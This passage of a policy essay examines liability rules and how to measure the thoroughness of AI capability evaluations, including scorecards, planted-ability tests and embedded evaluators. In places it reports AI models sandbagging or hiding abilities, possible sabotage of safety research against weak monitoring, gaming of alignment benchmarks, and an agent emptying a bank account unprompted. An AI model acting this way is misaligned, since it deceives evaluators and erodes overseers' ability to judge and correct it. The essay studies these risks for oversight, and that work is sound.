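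Ignorance should also protect an AI developer less than it protects a chemical company. Wagner acknowledges that the argument may not hold for harms that appear immediately, because their causes are easier to trace. A break-in is usually that kind of harm, particularly if the developer's own servers recorded what the model did. Testing an AI model is also much cheaper than testing a chemical. A government study of one chemical took about six to eight years, whereas a plaintiff's expert with access to the same version of the model could rerun the warehouse developer's exercises with a large token budget for about $2,000.

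There are exceptions. A chatbot's effect on someone's mental health over many months may be as hard to isolate as a chemical's effect on the body. Ramakrishnan also points out that victims may struggle to prove which model an attacker used if the attacker downloaded it. That difficulty gives a developer a reason to release a model's weights, even though releasing them may be more dangerous.

### What the remedies would change

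The objection covers three decisions, and a remedy that improves one can make another worse:

| Remedy | Whether to test | How hard to elicit | Whether to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for failing to test | More reason to test | As hard as a court is likely to demand | Little change |
| Credit for good records | More reason, if the developer expects to act on the results | Harder, if juries and insurers can recognise good work | More reason to publish evidence of care |
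| Strict liability | More reason, if victims can prove causation | Until more testing would cost more than it saves in compensation | Less need to hide knowledge, but still a reason to hide evidence of causation |
| Malfunction rule | More reason to test for misbehaviour | Harder for propensities, with little change for misuse | Little change before a lawsuit, but more reason to produce records during one |
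| Required testing | No choice | As hard as the regulator can enforce | Whatever the law requires |
| Safe harbour for meeting a standard | Strong reason to test | Up to the standard and no further | Depends on the standard |
| Privilege for test results | More reason to test | Harder, because a bad result can't be used in court | Less, because publication could forfeit the privilege |

### Making ignorance expensive

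The duty to test already makes it risky for a developer to remain ignorant, but the duty's effect is limited because the injured party must also prove that testing would have prevented the harm. In the earlier example, the warehouse owner had only a 48% chance of showing that better testing would have saved the vaccines.

Wagner proposes a rule with three levels. A manufacturer that skipped minimal testing would have to prove that its product didn't cause the harm. If it had done the minimal testing, the ordinary rules would apply. A manufacturer that completed comprehensive tests, published them and found little risk would be immune, even if later research proved it wrong. Margaret Berger, another law professor, would also remove the plaintiff's burden of proving causation if a company had failed to test adequately or warn the public.

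Of the three invented developers, Arden would probably fall into the first group, Bexley into the second and Corrin into the third. The presumption would need adapting, because the warehouse owner can already prove that the model took part in the attack. A court could instead presume that a proper test would have prevented the attack, unless Arden proved otherwise.

Pierce objects that courts are bad at deciding whether testing was adequate and would too often decide that it wasn't. Testing a substance cost anywhere from less than $10,000 for the simplest useful test to an estimated $231 million for a new drug, and a jury would have to decide how much testing within that range was enough. This is a good objection to asking juries whether elicitation was adequate overall, but it is weaker against a short list of minimum requirements, because a jury can easily establish whether Arden gave its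 model a command line.

Courts could also order the missing research. Lahav (2020) proposes this in *The Knowledge Remedy*, arguing that plaintiffs can't afford the studies they need and defendants have reasons not to do them. Wagner (2022) builds on Lahav's idea in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, arguing that liability rules should force companies to investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal*, a critical blog post, replies that plaintiffs and their supporters have funded studies in many cases. For plaintiffs in an AI case, access to the model would probably matter more than money.

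Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that cause harm after failing to investigate or disclose harmful incidents, or to hire independent evaluators. Another option is to penalise a developer after a catastrophe if it omitted a precaution that a comparable company used and that might have prevented the harm. If one company used a better elicitation method, all its competitors could then face pressure to use it too. Ramakrishnan still doubts that such penalties could fully offset the incentive not to investigate.

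### Do good records lower the risk?

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that thorough documentation can reduce a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers on how good records of nuclear operators' risk management could lower liability and make insurance easier to obtain. They also describe how, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear industry complied with formal procedures while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

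The nuclear research is encouraging, but it helps most when the records show a company acting on what it found, and the warehouse developer's records show its chief executive refusing to act. Aviation, another of their examples, doesn't show that companies will keep thorough records voluntarily, because aviation rules require them. A developer also doesn't know what its records will contain when it decides whether to test. If it expects to ignore bad results, the prospect of credit for good records gives it little reason to test.

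### Would strict liability help?

Weil argues that negligence law can't deal properly with dangers that current science can't predict or prevent, because a court can't name a precaution the developer should have taken. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm anyway. In the earlier example, if victims always recovered exactly their losses, not testing would cost the developer $10 million and testing would cost it $4.5 million, because what it learned would help it reduce its costs.

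A Rhode Island bill, S0358, would come close to this. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) reports that the bill would hold developers liable for injuries to people who weren't using the model, if the same conduct by a human would have been negligent or intentional. The developer could be liable even if it had been very careful.

Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's account of negligence, arguing that a court can find the decision to release a dangerous model careless in itself. Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability would at best partly remove the disincentive to test. Evidence that a developer knew of a danger would still increase punitive damages, and probably awards for pain and suffering. Victims would still have to prove causation. If they could do so 20% of the time without test records and 80% of the time with them, the developer would pay $2 million if it didn't test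 and $4 million if it did, even without punitive damages. Negligence at least gives a developer a competing reason to test, since a jury may hold a failure to test against it.

Ramakrishnan's other main argument concerns disasters that would bankrupt the developer. In one example, a developer with assets of $5 billion could cause $200 billion of damage and can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns work out its expected costs:

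| Programme | Price | Remaining risk | Expected total under strict liability | Total under negligence, if a court accepts it as reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme because it can't lose more than $5 billion. Ramakrishnan says a negligence rule would give it a significant incentive to choose either of the others. The figures support this for the advanced programme, if a court would accept it as reasonable care. But if the court demanded the comprehensive programme, the developer would still do better buying the basic one for $10 million and accepting $50 million of expected liability. Ramakrishnan accepts that no liability rule deals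 adequately with harms this large. Weil would combine strict liability with punitive damages, so a developer that caused a smaller accident could have to pay for the larger disaster it had risked.

Bankruptcy hardly matters when the loss is a few million dollars. In such cases, strict liability would improve the incentive to test if victims could prove causation from server logs or their own experts' tests, without the developer's records.

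### Reaching a jury without the test records

Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule adapts an old doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur*, under which an accident can itself be evidence of carelessness. A malfunction could mean conduct that would be a serious legal wrong if a human did it, or a breach of a clear expectation of safety. If an AI agent emptied a stranger's bank account unprompted, the stranger could get the case to a jury without obtaining any test logs, so having no test records would no longer protect the developer. It would seriously weaken the developer's defense if the developer also had to prove that it took care.

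The rule would also help plaintiffs who can't find an expert. Many people qualified to explain these tests have worked for the leading companies, and Ramakrishnan supposes that many still own shares in them or have friends there.

The rule might lead plaintiffs to investigate less, so the public would learn less about how developers make decisions. Ramakrishnan expects the prospect of punitive damages to keep plaintiffs investigating, as it seems to have done in *Raine*. The rule also gives developers little reason to look for abilities that a customer might deliberately misuse.

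### Requiring the tests

A legal requirement to test removes the choice of whether to test, but only if a regulator can enforce it. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA require manufacturers to test chemicals. In 1991 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the EPA had received results on only 22 chemicals since the Act passed and had assessed the results for 13.

Part of the problem was that the EPA had to justify its demands for testing. Wagner describes a case in which a court sent back a testing requirement because the agency had limited evidence that people might be exposed to the chemical. Manufacturers test new drugs and pesticides much more because they must do so before selling them. For AI, this suggests making elicitation a condition of release, since a regulator that first had to show that a model was dangerous would need the results of the tests it was trying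 to order.

Compulsory testing also weakens the objection to using the results in court, because a developer can't avoid producing them. The developer could still choose a weak test set-up, so Ramakrishnan wants independent experts or officials to have the legal power to check the work.

### Protecting developers that test

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. California's SB 813, as AI Frontiers described the proposal in June 2025, would shield AI developers against liability claims if they complied with third-party standards. This would give developers a strong reason to test to the standard, but no reason to test beyond what it required. If the standard allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a developer could stop there even if the score was still rising. AI Frontiers also warns that too much emphasis on procedure could produce paperwork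 without improving safety.

Under Wagner's immunity, a patient injured because Corrin's model had hidden its abilities might receive nothing. Corrin would also have less reason to monitor its customers after a clean result. Kierans and colleagues suggest a less drastic bargain, modelled on a US law that caps liability for nuclear accidents. Developers would accept certification of their safety practices in return for a cap on their liability. Victims could still recover compensation up to the cap, but the cap would not limit the harm itself.

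A privilege for test results would keep them out of court without ending the victim's claim. The warehouse developer could then test as hard as it liked, but the owner might never learn about the score of twenty-five. A privilege can also spread. According to *Tobacco Lawyers and the Case For Cover-up Reform*, tobacco companies' lawyers took control of the search for outside scientists, and a federal judge later concluded that this was an attempt to abuse attorney–client privilege. A narrower rule could protect a result only if the developer promptly reported it to a regulator and acted on it, which would have given the chief executive a reason to listen to the head of safety.

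*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes protecting outside researchers who test released models. It reports that leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most sensitive flaws, and that some companies had suspended researchers' accounts. Under the proposal, companies would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws. Injured people would keep their claims against developers, and a developer would gain less by not testing its own models, because an outside researcher could find a capability and publish the finding.

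## How could the thoroughness of an evaluation be measured?

Regulators need a way to tell careful testing from careless testing before they can reward it, and juries need the same before they can punish carelessness. They could look at what the developer reported, how much work its testers did, or how good those testers are at finding abilities that somebody has deliberately hidden. A developer can do well on any one of these measures and still miss a dangerous ability.

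### What developers report

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about elicitation with Appendix 3.2 of the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had described some of their methods. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had mentioned none.

The three descriptions varied in how much they would help an outsider. Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its hacking tests. In its tests of weapons knowledge, it used a helpful-only model and rewrote prompts after studying the failures. OpenAI reported 12 attempts at each capture-the-flag exercise, but did not specify which tests used its helpful-only model or its scaffolding. Google DeepMind listed budgets of 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours for tests of machine-learning research. Both budgets come to about 32 hours, so reporting only the total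 would have hidden how the time was divided, which could easily affect the score.

That comparison is more than a year old, and newer models have replaced those it covered. A developer that published nothing may still have tested well in private. A long list of methods also does not show that any of them worked.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rated the written safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A policy that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

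These ratings measure whether a company has made a commitment, so a developer that promises little but tests well would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ from what a company has written, and they found that phrases such as "as appropriate" make it hard to determine whether a company has kept its word. The ratings are more useful for showing what is feasible. If one company has committed to a precaution, its competitors can't easily call it impractical. The same argument defeated the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*.

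STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a reporting standard for individual tests, which makes it closer to what a court would need. It initially covers chemical and biological benchmarks and comes with a three-page template for developers. Under a standard like this, the warehouse developer would have had to describe how it elicited the model when it reported three out of forty.

Barnett and Thiergart go further in a second 2024 paper, *Declare and Justify*, which proposes that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that the elicitation was adequate and the proxy tasks were valid. A developer that couldn't justify its assumptions would have to stop development. Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions can't yet be justified, so the rule would stop a lot of development. Requiring disclosure would be valuable even if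 developers didn't have to stop. Bexley, the invented developer that followed industry custom, would have had to disclose its assumption that no attacker would use more than 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and any competent reader would have questioned it.

Reports can also mislead by leaving things out. In October 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report and saw the private version, which included examples of worrying behaviour and how the company's monitoring had responded. METR concluded that two ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public information suggested, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

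### How much work the testers did

Testers can count tokens, attempts and expert hours, and record whether they used a helpful-only model or fine-tuned a copy. An outsider can check these figures against logs and invoices. But effort doesn't guarantee accurate results. In the sandbagging game at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had up to 240 person-hours to examine five models and classified only two correctly.

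The amount of effort in an evaluation is more informative when compared, target by target, with what a likely misuser would put in. Bexley gave its model ten attempts at each exercise, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or at most 25 million tokens per exercise. If the customer who attacked the warehouse made 300 attempts of the same length, that would be 750 million tokens on one target, thirty times as much. Bexley may have used more tokens in total, but it spread them over forty exercises, whereas an attacker can concentrate on one target.

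A developer can also check whether its score was still rising when it stopped. This may need no extra runs, because Bexley could look up how many tokens its model had used when it solved each exercise. Suppose the model had solved one exercise within 250,000 tokens and three within 2.5 million. Its score would have risen by five percentage points for a tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat a score as nearly level only if that rise is below one point. If the trend continued, the model would solve between five and six exercises within 50 million tokens.

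Testers can draw the same kind of curve for expert hours, prompts tried or fine-tuning examples. For red-teaming, a formula by I. J. Good and Alan Turing roughly estimates the chance that the next attempt will reveal something new. It divides the number of things the team has found exactly once by the number of attempts. If a red team made 400 attempts and found 12 kinds of jailbreak only once each, the chance is about 3%. At that rate, another 100 attempts would reveal about three more kinds, so a team that stops there will probably miss several.

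A flat curve shows that more of the same work would achieve little, but not what a different method, such as giving the model a command line, would achieve. A model that was sandbagging might also produce a flat curve, however much work the evaluators did.

### Whether the testers find what is there

A more direct measure is to give testers a model whose abilities somebody else already knows. In its protocol, METR suggests that evaluators run their whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, and check whether the score is reasonable. It also suggests using a password-locked model, which shows a certain ability only when the prompt contains a secret password.

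A public institute could turn this into an examination. It might prepare twenty models with one hidden ability each, mix in some that hide nothing, and ask a developer's testers to use their normal methods on all of them. If the testers recovered 17 of the 20 abilities, their success rate would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 97%. Recovering 85 out of 100 would narrow the interval to about 76% to 91%. The models that hide nothing would help identify testers who see sandbagging where there is none, as the team in the auditing game tended to.

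The earlier calculation with Hand's formula assumed that a basic test had a 40% chance of finding a dangerous ability and a better one had an 80% chance. An examination could estimate both chances, at least for planted abilities, so that lawyers wouldn't have to guess them. Real abilities may be harder to find, so failing the examination would be stronger evidence against a team than passing would be in its favour.

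Another way to check an evaluation is to have a second team try to beat its score. Under METR's protocol, evaluators declare that they don't expect another team to improve significantly on their result, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. METR proposes testing these declarations afterwards by having another team try to do better and by comparing the projected abilities with what the model turns out to do.

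METR's wording leaves room for argument about what counts as a significant improvement. A more useful declaration would contain numbers, such as "Two engineers with two weeks and $20,000 will not get this model past eight exercises." After a developer had signed ten such declarations, outsiders would know how often it had been wrong. To be fair to the developer, the second team would have to use only methods that were public on the release date and any the developer had kept private.

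If both teams work independently, their results can also indicate how many solvable exercises they both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. Suppose one team gets a model to solve 12 exercises and another gets it to solve 15, with 9 in common. The model can then solve an estimated 12 × 15 / 9 = 20 exercises. The teams have found 18 between them, so there are probably about two more. This estimate is likely to be too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy exercises, and because it leaves out any that need a method neither team tried.

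Reading transcripts is a cheaper check than hiring a second team. Under METR's protocol, a reviewer confirms that every failed run has an explanation and that the testers were entitled to leave the failure uncorrected. This would catch refusals and bugs that lowered the score, but it wouldn't reveal what the model could have done with better tools.

### Who could do the checking

All of these checks need someone with access to the model and a reason to report honestly. Until autumn 2026, outside evaluators worked mostly with models and documents the developer had selected. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, lists among its sources five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's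 lawyers and communications staff before publishing.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting "embedded" evaluators work inside their companies.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 reports that the team has six members, who have company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. They can't see customer data, information about the models' structure, or anything covered by attorney–client privilege. The exception for privileged material gives a company some reason to route awkward discussions through its lawyers.

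OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its own access isn't comparable to that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. The terms of three of these arrangements differ considerably:

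| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with internal tools and systems | Anthropic can't block a report, but can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training records and monitoring systems | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
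| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo's staff can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that evaluators find their blind spots by talking to employees. She also objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to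 speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The first large result shows the value and limits of this access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to say that it had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

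A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), writing for Anthropic on 4 December, refused because the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

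Evaluators with enough access sometimes disagree with the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was more critical of Anthropic's methods in its October review. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because their abilities were limited, but doubted that the methods would reliably have detected a high risk. An evaluation can reach the right answer without being thorough, so a developer's record of correct predictions is weak evidence of thoroughness if all its models so far have been fairly safe.

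Most of this embedded work concerns alignment, monitoring and the pace of research, and would not have tested whether the warehouse developer's score of three was too low. A review by SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, came closer to such a test. 春夏冬 describes how SecureBio checked Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks from Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 further pages, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with the company's conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider access after the next one.

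Who pays for an evaluation also matters, because a firm that depends on a developer for future work has a reason not to embarrass it. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but has argued that the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund.

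### A short scorecard

The scorecard below combines the three kinds of measure. The developer earns two points for each line it completed fully, one for each it completed in part, and none otherwise. On the line for the second team, it earns two points if that team failed to raise the score by more than five exercises, and one if an outsider only reviewed the transcripts.

Suppose Bexley released its model on 15 December 2026 with a score of three out of forty exercises. A second team then tried to beat that score using only methods public by that date. It completed six exercises with 50 million tokens, and twenty-five when it added scaffolding that researchers had published in August. The last column shows how Bexley would have scored if it had released the same model on 15 January 2026, after the same tests. The second team would have completed only five exercises with the methods public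 by then.

| Measure | What Bexley did | December 2026 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting:** set-up | Published its prompts, tools, token limit, number of runs and model version | 2 | 2 |
| **Reporting:** assumptions | Stated that attackers would use no more tokens than its testers, but gave no reason | 1 | 1 |
| **Effort:** resources | Supplied a command line and ten attempts, with 2.5 million tokens each | 1 | 2 |
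| **Effort:** curve | Stopped while the score was rising by five points per tenfold increase | 0 | 0 |
| **Effort:** access | Used a helpful-only model, but didn't fine-tune a copy on correct solutions | 1 | 1 |
| **Performance:** planted abilities | Recovered six out of ten | 1 | 1 |
| **Performance:** second team | Invited one to try | 0 | 2 |
| **Performance:** declaration | Signed a specific one, but had no record of earlier ones | 1 | 1 |
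| **Total out of 16** | | **7** | **10** |

Bexley loses three points because it released eleven months later with the same tests. By then, AISI had published its evidence for larger budgets in March, and anyone could use the August scaffolding. If a third team used even better scaffolding from February 2027 and solved thirty-one exercises, neither column would change.

The separate lines are more informative than the total. In December, Bexley earned three of the four points for reporting but only four of the twelve for effort and performance. A developer with poor paperwork and excellent testers could also score seven. The planted-ability result is uncertain, since recovering six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. Bexley could have learned about the rising curve before release at no cost, so its failure to do so is more serious than one lost line suggests.

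### Gaming, secrecy and cost

If a good score protected developers from lawsuits, some would work on the score more than on the testing. Bexley could flatten its curve by choosing exercises so difficult that the model fails them at any budget. It could also let its testers practise on the same kind of lock that the examiners use, or hire a weak second team. An outside body could prevent most of this by selecting the exercises, planting the abilities and assigning a second team whose own examination results are public.

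Judging developers by what their competitors do has a similar weakness. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to other developers, which could let standards decline across the industry. A scorecard based on published methods is harder to weaken this way, because academics and government institutes publish methods too.

Some details should stay secret, such as prompts that make a model explain how to culture a dangerous virus, because they would help an attacker as much as an evaluator. The developer could publish the scorecard and give the transcripts to a regulator or an embedded evaluator. Commercial secrets are different, because releasing them would mostly hurt the developer's business. Anthropic gave a commercial reason for its redactions in the METR report, though it also has a safety argument, since the information could speed up competitors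 whose precautions may be worse. Neither reason rules out showing the evidence to a parliamentary committee or a court in confidence.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about relying too heavily on evaluators whose evidence nobody else can see. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and developers' training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If evaluators publish only their judgements, other researchers can't improve the methods. This objection is stronger for checks of propensity than for checks of capability, because a second team can test a capability result by seeing whether it can get the model to solve more exercises.

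A large developer could afford the whole scorecard, but a small one may struggle to, particularly if it sells agents. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) projects that Anthropic and Accenture will each invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that testing a complete agent, including the software around the model, remains expensive.

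Some lines take much less time and money than others, though. Declaring assumptions takes an afternoon, and Bexley could have tested with the larger token budget for about $2,000. The second team and the planted abilities are the expensive items. A public institute could make one set of locked models and use it to examine many teams, and small developers could hire a team that had already passed. A second team would be necessary only for models that came near a dangerous threshold or were still improving when testing stopped.

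### Could a court use the score?

Planted abilities and checked declarations could supply the error rates that elicitation has so far lacked and that a judge would look for under *Daubert*. But the scorecard's total has no error rate, because nobody has shown that evaluations with higher totals miss less. Researchers could test this by scoring fifty evaluations, sending a second team to each, and checking whether the evaluations with higher scores had smaller elicitation gaps. They would have to leave the scorecard's line for the second team out of the total, or the result would be partly circular.

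Until somebody does that, an expert witness would do better to use the individual lines. A juror can understand that Bexley's score was still rising when it stopped testing, and that continuing would have cost little. A total such as "seven out of sixteen" depends on how many points the designer gave each line, even though it sounds more scientific, and jurors might treat anything below half as a failing grade.

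The second team's result would help the warehouse owner prove what Bexley should have known, because it shows what public methods could reveal on the release date. It couldn't prove what Bexley did know, since the team did its work after release, but an embedded evaluator's report could. For example, the unredacted version of Transluce's findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A plaintiff who wanted to prove that a model could do what such a report described would normally need the evaluator to testify, because the evaluator is an outsider. To prove that the company had been warned, the plaintiff would only have to show who received the report and when.
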